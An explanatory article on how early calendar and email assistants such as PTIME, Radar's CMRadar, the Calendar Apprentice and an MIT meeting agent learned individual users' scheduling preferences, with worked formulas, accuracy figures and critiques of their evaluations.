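# How early calendar and email assistants learned individual preferences: CALO's PTIME and Carnegie Mellon's Radar

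## What a calendar and email assistant has to learn about its user

Calendar and email assistants are programs that arrange meetings, sort messages and keep track of tasks for one person. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to make these programs adapt to the individual, mostly by having them learn from the user's choices and corrections. Two American projects of the 2000s, CALO at the research institute SRI International and Radar at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this on a large scale.

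A calendar assistant has to learn its user's preferences because people resolve the same scheduling conflict differently. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of Alice, who wants 90 minutes with Bob and Chris next Tuesday afternoon, when no such slot exists. Some people would cut the meeting to 60 minutes and keep the afternoon. Others, including Alice, would rather have the full 90 minutes on Tuesday morning. According to the paper, most users would like to see both options, with the one they favor at the top. A program can find both by searching calendars for gaps, but to rank them correctly it needs some idea of which one Alice would prefer.

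Email raises the same problem. Suppose a message announces that corporate visitors will arrive on a certain day at a certain hour. The administrator who allocates meeting rooms must treat it as a task and reserve a conference room from just after the visitors arrive, while someone who only plans to attend the meeting can treat it as information. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues used this case in *RADAR* to argue that the software must learn separately for each user what counts as a task. The two readers differ in their jobs more than in their tastes, so "preference" is a slightly loose word here, but as with Alice, the right response to the same input depends on the user.

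### The two projects

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for both projects through its Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program. The program was called "Perceptive Assistant that Learns" when DARPA (2003) announced the contracts that July. SRI received $22 million and Carnegie Mellon $7 million, each for the first phase of a five-year contract, though IT World Canada reported the $7 million as Radar's first-year funding. Radar, short for Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning, had started in May 2003. SRI's award for CALO ran from May 2003 to May 2008, according to *Memory-Based Meta-Level Reasoning for Interactive Knowledge Capture*, a project page from ISI, one of SRI's subcontractors.

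CALO was by far the larger project. SRI had subcontracts with 20 other institutions, including Carnegie Mellon. A later SRI page, *Artificial intelligence*, gives figures of $150 million over five years and more than 300 researchers, but doesn't make clear whether they cover CALO alone or the whole PAL program.

Within CALO, PTIME, the Personalized Time Manager, handled the calendar. When a user enters a meeting request, PTIME computes candidate schedules, shows some of them and records which one the user picks. A learning component then adjusts the preference model before the next request. In *A Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues hoped that users would come to trust the program and let it make more decisions alone. They also expected resistance, since many busy people strongly dislike giving up control of their time.

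Radar started with email, scheduling, webmaster duties and space planning, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Developing a Cognitive Assistant for the Workplace*. Each person had their own calendar agent, called CMRadar, which kept their calendar and negotiated meeting times with colleagues' agents. Radar also picked out tasks from incoming email, put them on a to-do list and suggested which to do next.

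### How a program can represent and learn a preference

A preference model is a formula or set of rules that scores or predicts what one person would choose. The simplest formula is a weighted sum. The program describes each candidate schedule by a number of features, such as how close it comes to the requested length, and gives each feature a weight:

score = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ

Here each z measures how well the candidate does on one feature, and each a is the importance of that feature to this user. With numbers invented for illustration, Alice and a colleague who cares more about the time of day would rank the same two candidates in opposite orders:

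| Candidate schedule | Length (z₁) | Time of day (z₂) | Alice: 0.8 z₁ + 0.2 z₂ | Colleague: 0.3 z₁ + 0.7 z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, Tuesday afternoon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 90 minutes, Tuesday morning | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The same features and formula apply to both people. Only the weights differ, so those are what a program using this kind of model has to learn. PTIME began with a weighted sum. Its later multi-criteria model also scored pairs of features, because a plain sum treats each feature as independent of the others. Other learning programs used rules instead of a formula. The Calendar Apprentice of the early 1990s, for example, used decision trees to suggest details of a meeting.

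The weights can be elicited or learned. A preference is elicited if Alice states on a setup screen that length matters more to her than time of day, and learned if the program infers this from her picking the long morning meeting. Neither is quite the same as her true preferences, meaning what she would want on reflection, which no program observes directly. Berry and colleagues listed several reasons to be cautious about asking users for their preferences. People may not bother to answer, may not know what they prefer, or may be unable to express it in the form the program offers. The questions can also change a preference or even create one.

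A program that learns from choices usually records them as pairwise preferences, training examples that each show the user preferring one option to another. For example, Alice prefers 90 minutes in the morning to 60 in the afternoon. If the program had shown her five candidates, a single pick would have produced four such pairs. Each pair carries little information. With the feature values in the table, and weights that add up to 1, Alice's choice implies only that length has more than two thirds of the weight, so 0.7 and 0.95 would both fit. Choices between other pairs would narrow the range, but every additional feature adds another weight to learn.

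Passive learning uses only what the user happens to do. Oh and Smith took this approach in CMRadar, as described in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences* (2005). If someone proposes 10 a.m. when 2 p.m. is also free, their program counts that as evidence that the person prefers 10 a.m. If someone cancels one meeting to make room for another, it infers that the new meeting matters more. The approach assumes, as the economic theory of revealed preference does, that people's choices show what they want.

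In active learning, the system chooses what to show or ask so as to gain information. It might include one candidate unlike its top choices to see whether Alice takes it. Scott Fahlman, one of Radar's leaders, gave IT World Canada a hypothetical example of how the two methods could work together. Over a few months, a manager keeps declining Friday meetings. Radar detects the pattern and asks whether the manager prefers to avoid Fridays, and the manager replies that mornings are out but afternoons are fine. Passive learning from the refusals alone had suggested too broad a rule, and one question corrected it. PTIME's designers also wanted both methods, along with direct advice from the user, such as not to schedule meetings just before lunch.

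How much a choice reveals about a user's preferences also depends on the request. Alice's request is over-constrained, meaning that no schedule can meet it in full and she must compromise on something. A request for an hour with Bob at any time next week, when both calendars are nearly empty, is under-constrained because many schedules would satisfy it, and the choice among them depends mostly on favorite days and hours. Over-constrained requests involve other trade-offs. In a sample dialogue written by PTIME's designers, a user called Helen asks for a group meeting early next week. The program offers her Monday at 10 without Bob, Tuesday at 4 overlapping a seminar, Monday at 10 with a report deadline at risk, or Tuesday at 11 if she moves a meeting with her boss. A model of only Helen's favorite hours could not rank these options. Berry and colleagues held that scheduling help is most useful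 in such situations, so the most valuable preferences to learn are also the more complicated ones.

For email the basic question is often yes or no: does this message contain a task of a given type? Researchers judge the answers by precision and recall. Suppose 100 messages arrive and 10 of them ask for a change of room. A program flags 8 messages, of which 6 really are such requests. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of right items that it flagged, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

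F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

The program classified 94 of the 100 messages correctly, but accuracy makes it look better than it was, because a program that flagged nothing would still score 90%. That program's recall and F1 would be zero, so Freed and colleagues described F1 as the stronger measure.

### What people at SRI weighed when they scheduled

If everyone made the same trade-offs, a programmer could set the weights once for all users, and the assistant would not need to learn them. To find out what people weigh when scheduling, Berry and colleagues held structured interviews with managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI. They asked how people liked to arrange their meetings and free time and, to bring out trade-offs, how they dealt with conflicts. The participants also recorded their schedules for a week, noting the meeting requests they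 made and received and how they negotiated with others.

The factors people named fell into seven groups. The first was importance, which covered how important the meeting was, how important it was to the person, and how important the person was to it. The next three were urgency, interest, and relationships with the host and other participants. The fifth was perturbation, meaning the effect on other meetings, and the sixth was stability, which people often described as the number of times a meeting had already moved. The last was preferences, both the person's own and other people's. Each person used only a handful of factors, from a list that was broadly the same for everyone.

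The researchers sorted the preferences that participants stated outright into four kinds:

- preferences about a particular meeting, such as the time of day;
- preferences about the calendar as a whole, such as how fragmented or dense it is, or how many meetings fall on one day;
- preferences about how to relax a request, such as staying close to the specified time or duration, or keeping the high-priority participants;
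- preferences about how to relax standing rules of the calendar, such as no overlaps, no Friday afternoon meetings because of child care, or no late meetings on carpool days.

Alice's choice between a shorter meeting and an earlier one belongs to the third kind. The fourth is hard to learn by passive observation, because the reason for the rule isn't in the calendar. A program may have a record of a user repeatedly refusing meetings on Friday afternoons, but no record that the user has to pick up a child then.

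The relative importance of the factors "varied considerably between subjects". This finding matters most for a learning assistant, and it fits the weighted sum rather well, because the sum uses a common list of features but gives each person their own weights. The finding is qualitative, though. The paper gives no number of participants and no measure of the variation, and everyone in the study worked for one research organization. The interviews support the claim that a single set of weights would serve some people badly, but they could not establish how badly, or how many people a sensible default would have satisfied.

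Berry and colleagues cited earlier studies in which people were reluctant to tell a scheduling system all their preferences unless doing so took little work and they saw the benefit, or someone required it. People who trusted an automated system still wanted to see the reasoning behind its decisions.

### Why a user's choices are difficult evidence

One person gives an assistant few examples to learn from. PTIME's designers thought that interrupting people with questions would be disruptive, so in daily use the program learned only from the selections people made anyway. Someone who sends five meeting requests a week through an assistant gives it about twenty choices in a month, and choices made when free slots are plentiful don't show whether that person would shorten a meeting or drop a participant. The program also performs worst when it is new. Freed and colleagues thought that perhaps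 the biggest unknown about Radar was whether users would tolerate relatively low performance while the system learned.

Preferences also change, sometimes abruptly. In their early account of PTIME, Berry and colleagues called this concept shift and described it as a known issue in calendar scheduling. If the person with the carpool stops sharing rides, months of refused late meetings become misleading evidence. In email, new colleagues and projects alter what counts as a task, so Radar's designers built its classifiers to adapt incrementally. Fahlman told Carnegie Mellon News that Radar had to understand its user's preferences "and how they change over time". A program with twenty choices a month has too few examples to discard old ones readily, but the longer it keeps them, the slower it is to detect a change.

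Even a recent choice may not reflect what a person prefers. Oh and Smith treated observed scheduling decisions as noisy evidence of preferences and named two causes of the noise. When a calendar is already full, a person proposes a time they like less because the better ones are taken. People also give way to colleagues of higher rank, so a meeting that the boss has set for 8 a.m. is weak evidence that anyone else likes 8 a.m. Oh and Smith left a third possibility for later work, that someone may keep a favorite slot free in case an important meeting comes up, which an observer could mistake for dislike of the slot.

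Users may also satisfice, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Berry and colleagues suspected that participants in their evaluation had done this, and cited earlier research on office calendars that found the habit common. Satisficing is especially harmful when a program learns from pairwise comparisons. If Alice takes the first of five candidates because it is acceptable, the program records four pairwise preferences, some of them against schedules she never looked at. Since the program also decides which candidate comes first, it may end up training on its own ranking.

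## The Calendar Apprentice and other learning calendars, 1991–1994

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon ran into many of these difficulties a decade before Radar. Its program, the Calendar Apprentice (CAP), went into routine use in June 1991, when a secretary began using it to manage a faculty member's meetings. In *Personal learning apprentices*, Mitchell (1991) argued that personal assistants of this kind were impractical because developing and maintaining a separate body of knowledge for each one cost too much. A program that learned its rules from the user could avoid much of that cost. In the first experiments, which covered two features of a meeting, CAP's learned rules performed about as well as rules written by hand.

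### From calendar entries to rules

When the user entered a meeting, CAP suggested a duration, a location, a day of the week and a start time. Each suggestion was a default that the user could accept or override. CAP learned passively from either choice, which gave it a training example made up of a description of the meeting and the value that ended up on the calendar. *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) reproduces one such example from Mitchell's calendar. It describes a meeting with one computer science faculty member from outside Mitchell's research group, not at lunchtime, in room "dh4301c".

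Overnight, CAP learned from the accumulated examples in four steps:

1. It took 120 of the latest 180 meetings and built a decision tree from them. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the meeting has one attendee and what that person's position is, with a prediction at the end of each branch. To predict durations, for example, the learning method looks for the question whose answers best separate short meetings from long ones, then repeats the search within each branch.
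2. It rewrote each branch as an if-then rule, with the answers along the branch as the conditions.
3. It pruned the rules, dropping conditions that did not appear to make them more accurate.
4. It merged the new rules with those from earlier nights and ranked the whole list by past accuracy.

Most of the rules were short. Blum later used a different learning method to extract rules of the same form from Mitchell's calendar. One predicts 30 minutes for a meeting with one person from the ECE department, and another predicts 60 minutes for a meeting with several research programmers. To rank such rules, CAP had to count how often each one predicted correctly. In an invented example, a rule that matched 20 meetings and predicted 17 of them correctly would be 85% accurate and rank above a rule that predicted 30 of 50 correctly. If a new meeting matched both rules, CAP would use the first.

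CAP gave its tree-building program only some of the available features of each meeting. It used 12 features to predict location, 11 for duration, 15 for start time and 16 for the day. In *Greedy attribute selection*, Caruana and Freitag (1994) found that on two of the calendar tasks, trees built from all the available features predicted new meetings poorly. With so few examples and so many features, some feature will fit the training meetings by chance, and the tree will treat that fit as a pattern. Caruana and Freitag tried five procedures that search for a better subset of features through a series of small improvements, and found that these could raise accuracy substantially.

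These rules model preferences only loosely, because they predict what will go on the calendar regardless of the reason. If meetings with a certain visitor last 30 minutes because the visitor always has a class afterwards, CAP still learns to predict 30 minutes. CAP also predicted each value separately, whereas PTIME would later score whole candidate schedules. No CAP rule could represent Alice's willingness to give up the afternoon to keep the full 90 minutes.

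### How often CAP was right

Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994), in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, reported results for two faculty members. CAP's suggestions were right 47% of the time on average, about twice the 24% that always suggesting the most common value would have achieved. The user would still have had to correct more than half of the defaults. Accuracy ranged from just under a third for the second user's start times to 69% for the same user's durations. Start times are probably harder to predict because there are more options and because they depend on when other people are free.

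The figures measure how well CAP's predictions matched the calendar, not how much time CAP saved or whether users would have preferred some other arrangement. They may also slightly overstate CAP's accuracy, because a default that a user accepted as merely good enough would have been counted as correct.

Blum tested whether 47% was low because people are unpredictable or because CAP's learning method was weak. Blum took the recorded meetings, 1,685 from two years of Mitchell's calendar and 554 from the second user's, and presented them in chronological order to a version of an algorithm called Winnow. This program uses thousands of very simple predictors, or "specialists", instead of a tree. Each specialist covers one pair of conditions, such as a meeting whose attendees are graduate students. When both conditions hold, it predicts the most common outcome of the last five such meetings. Otherwise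 it makes no prediction. The program then adds up the weights of the specialists predicting each outcome and suggests the outcome with the largest total.

Every specialist starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its weight whenever it is wrong. Its weight grows by half when it is right and the program as a whole is wrong. This favors specialists that correct the others' mistakes over those that are merely accurate. When Blum instead increased a specialist's weight after every correct prediction, performance dropped.

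| Value predicted | Mitchell: CAP | Mitchell: Winnow | Second user: CAP | Second user: Winnow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64% | 75% | 33% | 71% |
| Duration | 63% | 71% | 69% | 73% |
| Start time | 34% | 51% | 32% | 58% |
| Day of week | 50% | 57% | 37% | 47% |
| Average | 53% | 63% | 43% | 62% |

Both programs used the same features. The average gaps of 10 and 19 points are far too large to be chance, which would move a figure by only one or two points. Winnow did better partly because it could learn after every meeting, while CAP learned only overnight. When Blum restricted Winnow to overnight updates, its averages fell to 59% and 56%, still well above CAP's. Adjusting the weights also helped, since with every weight fixed at 1 and only overnight updates, Winnow averaged just 44% and 32%, no better than CAP. Blum tried several variants on the same two calendars, so the final version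 may suit them unusually well. Even so, much of CAP's error evidently came from its learning method, and the users' habits were more regular than its scores suggested.

### Acting only on the surest cases

The 47% average combines cases that CAP could predict very well with cases where it was close to guessing. That average seems far too low for a program that is supposed to make decisions alone, but the ranked list of rules offered a way to separate the two kinds of cases. If CAP used only its best rules, its coverage (the share of cases in which it makes a prediction) would fall, and its accuracy on the remaining cases should rise.

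Mitchell and colleagues measured this trade-off on meetings that took place after CAP had learned the rules. In one set of 52 rules, the top rule covered 33% of later meetings and was right about 95% of those. All 52 rules covered nearly every meeting, with 67% accuracy.

For 100 later meetings, the top rule would make 33 suggestions, about 31 right and 2 wrong. The full list would make close to 100, about 67 right and 33 wrong. The other 51 rules add roughly 36 right suggestions and 31 wrong ones, so their suggestions are right only slightly more than half the time.

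For default values on a form, the full list is still the better choice, because overriding a wrong default takes hardly more effort than filling in a blank. Sending invitations without asking is different. Suppose that each correct automatic decision saves the user one minute and each wrong one takes c minutes to repair. With accuracy p, acting automatically pays only if

p > (1 − p) × c, or c < p / (1 − p)

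For the top rule, the limit is 0.95/0.05, or 19 minutes. For the extra suggestions from the other 51 rules, it is just over one minute, and moving a meeting after the invitations have gone out usually takes longer than that. This difference supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that the agent should handle only the cases it is sure of and leave the rest to the user.

The proposal depends on there being enough such cases, and their number varied with the value CAP had to predict. According to Blum, CAP never exceeded 74% accuracy on the durations of Mitchell's meetings, however few of them it predicted. A user who demanded 95% accuracy would have had to set every duration by hand. Winnow predicted only when one outcome received a large enough share of the specialists' votes. At 50% coverage, it was 86% accurate, compared with about 70% for CAP.

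Scheduling a whole meeting without help is also harder than predicting a single value, because a program has to get the day, time, duration and location all right. If each prediction were 95% accurate and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time.

### Learning faster than the semester changes

CAP's accuracy fell at semester boundaries. Seminars moved to other days and people took on new courses, so rules that had been reliable in December were wrong in January. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a learning system can work only if it learns a user's preferences before those preferences change. They estimated that learning took a month or two and that preferences stayed stable for about four months.

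So CAP met the condition, but only narrowly. If learning takes one month, the program is useful for the remaining three months of each semester, but if it takes two, the user has a poorly trained assistant for half the semester.

CAP learned from the latest 180 meetings, which made the problem worse. Mitchell had 1,685 meetings over two years, or about 70 a month, so 180 meetings covered roughly two and a half months. A month into a new semester, around 110 of them would still date from before it. A shorter window would drop the old meetings sooner but leave fewer examples to learn from, and CAP's designers had chosen 180 because it worked well in practice.

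Blum objected that a single fixed window for all events discards rare but useful ones and still adapts slowly to small changes. Each of Winnow's specialists instead keeps its own last five cases. If the weekly artificial intelligence seminar moves from Monday to Friday, the relevant specialist switches its prediction to Friday after three mistakes, because three of its five stored cases are then Fridays. A specialist for an annual meeting still keeps the last one, no matter how many other meetings have happened since.

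Learning time therefore depends partly on how a program organizes its memory, so the month or two that Mitchell and colleagues reported was not determined by their users alone. Even with better memory, Winnow's accuracy in predicting locations also dipped around the semester boundaries, because records from the autumn don't include the room of a seminar that starts in the spring.

Blum concluded that the same features stayed important from one semester to the next, even though the right response to them changed. For instance, a seminar's name remained a good predictor of its time and place after both had changed. The evidence came from a related algorithm that permanently discarded predictors that performed poorly early on. Across a wide range of settings, this barely reduced later accuracy. If different features had become important each semester, accuracy should have fallen more, because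 some of the discarded predictors would have been needed.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed to shorten the learning time by pooling data from several users. If ten people in a department used CAP, the program would have about ten times as many meetings to learn from each month and could learn the new seminar's room before any one person had entered it often. Pooling helps most with regularities that people share, and would help less with a preference that only one person has, such as keeping Friday afternoons free.

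### The meeting agent at MIT

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes an agent built at the MIT Media Lab. The agent predicted how a user would respond to a meeting invitation, for example by accepting, declining or asking for another time. It used memory-based learning, which does not form rules. It stored each situation it observed together with the user's action. When a new invitation arrived, it found the five most similar situations and predicted the response from what the user had done in them.

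The agent described each situation by 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule for that day and week. It computed the distance between two situations as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. These differences were based on the user's past behavior, so the agent treated two colleagues as similar if the user had responded to their invitations in the same way. It gave more weight to a feature if its value in the new situation had been a good predictor of the user's past actions.

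Each of the five nearest cases then counted toward the action the user had taken in it, and closer cases counted for more:

score of an action = sum of 1/d over the cases with that action

where d is the distance to the case. Suppose the user accepted in four of the five cases, at distances 2, 4, 5 and 8, and declined in the fifth, at distance 6. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 1.075, and declining scores 1/6 = 0.17, so the agent predicts that the user will accept.

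It also computed a confidence level for the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (dₚ/nₚ) / (dₒ/nₒ)) × n/5

Here dₚ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and nₚ is the number of such cases among the five that lie within a set maximum distance. The terms dₒ and nₒ are the same measures for other actions, and n is nₚ + nₒ. If all five cases in the example lie within the maximum, confidence is (1 − (2/4)/(6/1)) × 5/5 = 0.92. If only the nearest acceptance and the refusal were within the maximum, confidence would drop to (1 − 2/6) × 2/5 = 0.27. The formula lowers confidence when past cases disagree and when too few of them are close. The result is not a probability, so a confidence of 0.92 does not mean that the agent is right 92% of the time.

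*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described two thresholds that determined how the agent used this number. Users could set both separately for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed the action in a report. A user might set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are hard to reverse. The thresholds gave users direct control over the same tradeoff between coverage and accuracy that Mitchell and colleagues explored with CAP's ranked rules.

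The MIT agent also learned from direct feedback. It kept ratings of how important other people and meeting topics were to the user, all neutral at first. After a wrong prediction, it explained its reasoning and asked the user whether it had given something too much or too little importance. If the user had accepted a meeting that the agent predicted they would decline, and gave the initiator's importance as the reason, the agent raised that person's rating a little. CAP could record that the user had overridden a suggestion but could not find out why.

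A third source of learning was the hypothetical example, which Kozierok and Maes planned in 1992 and included a year later. They illustrate it with a related agent for email. The user makes up a message that specifies only the sender and drags it into a folder. The agent stores this as a case whose other features match anything, which gives it a precedent for all later mail from that sender. Users can thus teach a preference before it is needed, which is useful at the start of a semester. The designers had not decided how much weight such a case should have relative to real ones, since a user may intend it as a strict rule or only as a default.

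Maes and Kozierok argued that memory-based learning could predict better than CAP's rules because it kept the details of every case. They also argued that it made explanations easier to understand, since the agent could justify a suggestion by showing the user a similar past situation. Their agent and CAP were never given the same test, so the claim about prediction remained unconfirmed. Blum's results give that claim some indirect support because the specialists also predict from a few remembered cases, but Winnow combined those cases with learned weights for thousands of simple rules.

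#### What the first experiment showed

Kozierok and Maes first tested the agents on synthetic users, whose fixed preferences they knew in advance. They invented a group of a professor, her director and six students, basing most of them on real people and making up a few for variety. They gave each person a regular schedule and preferred meeting times. Then they wrote a series of meeting requests covering several months, chose each person's responses to fit those characteristics, and presented the requests and responses to the agents.

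All seven agents in the test eventually made mostly correct predictions. Their confidence in correct predictions tended to rise, while their confidence in almost all wrong ones stayed low. The low confidence in wrong predictions matters more for delegation, because a confidence threshold protects the user only if wrong predictions fall below it. The researchers excluded each agent's first five predictions as essentially random, and they reported the results in graphs, without an overall accuracy figure.

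How quickly an agent improved depended on its user. One synthetic user had complex and unusual preferences but disliked setting up regular weekly meetings. This user's agent received many separate, similar requests, so it could more easily work out which features mattered. A weekly meeting needs only one decision and therefore yields only one example.

The agents also twice had to find a time for a meeting of the whole group. Each agent rated the times when everyone was free by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation for that time. The program then added up the ratings, weighting each person's by the importance that the other participants assigned to that person. The first result suited everybody. The second was less convenient for two people, but a manual check found no time that would have suited the whole group better. Importance could be negative, so if the program applied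 the formula literally, someone whom the others rated low enough would pull the meeting toward times they disliked.

The experiment showed that the method could learn consistent preferences from a few dozen examples. It could not show how the agent would handle people who change their minds or defer to their boss, because the experimenters had chosen every response to fit a character with fixed preferences. Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning, and in 1993 they were just starting to test the calendar agent in their own office.

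#### Borrowing another user's experience

Maes and Kozierok named two conditions under which a learning agent makes sense. Users must behave repetitively, or there is nothing to learn, and they must differ from one another. The second condition limits the benefit of pooling users' records, because the more people differ, the less an agent can learn about one person from another's record.

*Collaborative Interface Agents*, a 1994 paper from the same laboratory, reported a small experiment using about 100 real email messages from each of two graduate students, called Calvin and Hobbes. Calvin's agent started with an empty memory. Working alone, it needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently, even with the "tell-me" threshold at only 0.1. When it could consult Hobbes's experienced agent, it made accurate and confident predictions from the start.

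Forty messages took Calvin little more than a day, but 40 meetings would take more than two weeks at the rate of Mitchell's calendar, so a calendar agent has more to gain from a colleague's experience. But the two students' similar habits made sharing easier. Both moved messages from the same music mailing list into a folder to read later, so one agent could safely copy that habit from the other. Hobbes deleted messages addressed to him personally after reading them, while Calvin filed his, so an agent that copied Hobbes would have deleted mail that Calvin wanted to keep. To guard against this, Calvin's agent adjusted its trust in Hobbes's agent after each action Calvin took. The paper gives no results for trust among several colleagues, the situation an office-wide pool would create.

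## CMRadar: inferring time preferences by watching negotiations, 2004–2005

CAP learned from the meetings that ended up on the calendar, and the MIT agent from the user's answers to invitations. CMRadar, the calendar agent in Carnegie Mellon's Radar project, had a richer record to learn from because it handled the messages in which people agree on a time. It could see which times a user proposed first, which they refused and which meetings they moved to make room for others. Jean Oh and Stephen Smith built programs that learned passively from this record. *Learning user preferences in distributed calendar scheduling* (Oh and Smith, 2004) dealt with preferred times of day. Their 2005 paper summarized that work and added a second learner to predict which existing meeting a user would give up.

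### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s to infer what consumers want from what they buy. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first, an observer using the theory infers that they prefer it. The inference is sound only if the observer knows which options the shopper had and the shopper was free to choose among them.

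Neither condition holds reliably when people schedule meetings, because calendars fill up and people defer to senior colleagues. Oh and Smith still assumed that choices reveal preferences, but they tried to give a choice less weight when the user was less free to choose.

The corrections required the user's current calendar, the requests they sent and received, their replies, the final meeting times, any meetings they moved or canceled, and everyone's rank in the organization. They also relied on the assumptions that all users negotiate by a common rule that favors the preferences of higher-ranked people, and that each user picks whatever looks best at the moment.

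### Votes for and against a time of day

The first learner gives each time slot in the day a score, which is the same for every day of the week. It collects votes in three tallies:

- **Proposed.** When the user initiates a meeting and proposes a slot, the slot gains 1 − density.
- **Confirmed.** When the participants settle on a slot, it gains 1 − density, in a separate tally for each rank of initiator.
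- **Refused.** When the user turns down a slot that is free on their calendar, the slot's refusal tally grows by 1.

Density is the number of occupied slots divided by the total number of slots. Suppose a calendar has 40 slots and meetings occupy 30 of them. Density is 0.75, so proposing 10:00 adds 0.25 to that slot's tally. If meetings occupy only 10 slots, the same proposal adds 0.75. The second choice is better evidence that the user likes 10:00, because they passed over 29 other free slots instead of 9.

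Density is a rough correction because it measures how many slots are occupied, not which ones. If the ten slots still free include all the user's favorites, choosing 10:00 from them is quite informative, but the choice still adds only 0.25.

The separate tallies for confirmed meetings account for rank, since people can insist on the times they like when negotiating with someone of lower rank. The program combines the tallies into one figure per slot using a weighted nearest-neighbor average, a method related to the MIT agent's practice of consulting the five most similar cases. Similarity depends partly on how close the initiator's rank is to the user's. Taken literally, this also gives less weight to meetings initiated by people ranked far below the user, although by Oh and Smith's reasoning those meetings should reveal the most about the user's preferences.

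The program then combines the three tallies:

total = w₁ × proposed + w₂ × confirmed − w₃ × refused

The 2005 paper gives no values for the three weights. The example below sets them all to 1 and uses invented tallies. The two proposals of 10:00 are the ones described above.

| Slot | Proposed | Confirmed | Refused | Total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
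| 14:00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| 16:00 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | −1.75 | −1.00 |

In the example, the last column rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes −1, the highest becomes 1, and the rest are spaced in proportion. This rescaling removes the overall strength of the preference, so a user who slightly favors mornings and one who refuses almost every afternoon meeting can end up with the same scores.

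The table leaves out a smoothing step. Before rescaling, the program averages each slot's total with those of its k nearest neighbors in time, giving closer slots more weight. Oh and Smith assumed that preferences change gradually over the day, so that someone who likes 10:00 probably also likes 10:30. Smoothing gives a sensible score to slots that have few votes of their own, but it can erase a narrow preference. Suppose the totals for 11:00, noon and 13:00 are 3, −1 and 2, and each neighbor counts half as much as the slot itself. The smoothed value for noon is (−1 + 1.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so a user who keeps noon free for lunch would appear to like noon meetings.

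Refusals have a large effect on the totals because calendar density does not reduce them. With equal weights, one refusal cancels four proposals made when the calendar is three-quarters full. Votes never expire, so if a user refuses 16:00 twenty times in the autumn and then becomes free at that hour, it would take 80 proposals at three-quarters density to cancel the refusals. Oh and Smith explicitly limited this learner to static preferences, but Mitchell's group had found that its users' preferences stayed stable for only about four months.

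### The four-person simulation

To test the time-of-day learner, Oh and Smith simulated an organization of four people. CMRadar agents served as synthetic users and scheduled meetings with one another while the learner collected votes. The researchers then had three preference models schedule the same new sequence of meetings: the user's true model, the learned one and a model with random scores. They judged each resulting calendar by the true model:

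quality = sum of the true scores of the slots used / number of meetings

They ran the test with relatively simple preferences and again with more complex ones. Both times, the learned model produced significantly better calendars than the random one, and its calendars differed in quality from the true model's by less than 0.04 at the 95% confidence level, or under 2% of the range on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2004 paper had called the two models' performance statistically indistinguishable. The limit of 0.04 is more informative, because a test with too few trials can also fail to distinguish models that differ a lot.

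This is a good result for such indirect evidence. The learner never had access to a synthetic user's scores, and other people's calendars and wishes influenced every meeting time it recorded. But the synthetic users had fixed preferences and followed the negotiation rule that the learner assumed. The simulation therefore tested the vote-counting method only under its own assumptions, leaving open whether they describe people in an office.

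The assumption about negotiation greatly affects what a learner can infer. Crawford and Veloso (2004), in *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, simulated agents at Carnegie Mellon that used a different rule. Each attendee's agent offered every free slot, and the initiator's agent chose its favorite among those that everyone had offered. They pointed out that only the initiator expresses a preference under this rule. A learner that treated the confirmed slot as evidence of an attendee's preference would be recording the initiator's preference instead, even if the attendee had the higher rank.

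The figure of 0.04 also describes the quality of the calendars, not the accuracy of the learned preferences. A model could be badly wrong about 17:00 without making the calendars worse if no meeting ever had to take place then. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a scheduling program, but it doesn't show that the learned curve was close to the true one.

Random scores were an easy baseline to beat. Mitchell's group had compared CAP with a program that always suggested the most common value. The equivalent here would have been one fixed curve for everybody, such as one favoring mid-morning. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning about the individual. The 2005 paper also doesn't report how many meetings the learner observed, so its learning speed can't be compared with that of CAP, which needed a month or two.

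### When a user refuses a free slot

Suppose Alice refuses a meeting at 15:00 on Thursday, when her calendar is empty. She may dislike meeting at that hour, or she may have a physiotherapy appointment that she never entered, have promised the slot to someone in person, or want to avoid this particular meeting. In each case the program adds a full vote against 15:00. Because it keeps one score per time of day, the vote counts against 15:00 on Mondays too. If physiotherapy made her refuse a Thursday meeting five weeks in a row, the program would add five votes against an hour that she may like on other days.

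The program could have detected some of these hidden reasons. Crawford and Veloso noted that a user of Microsoft Outlook may refuse a slot marked as free because an earlier request has claimed it in the meantime. Their own agents could reserve a slot for only one pending meeting at a time and had to reject other requests for it. Oh and Smith's learner had access to incoming and outgoing requests, so it could have ignored refusals of slots that were under negotiation for another meeting, but it still could not have detected the appointment or the promise in the corridor.

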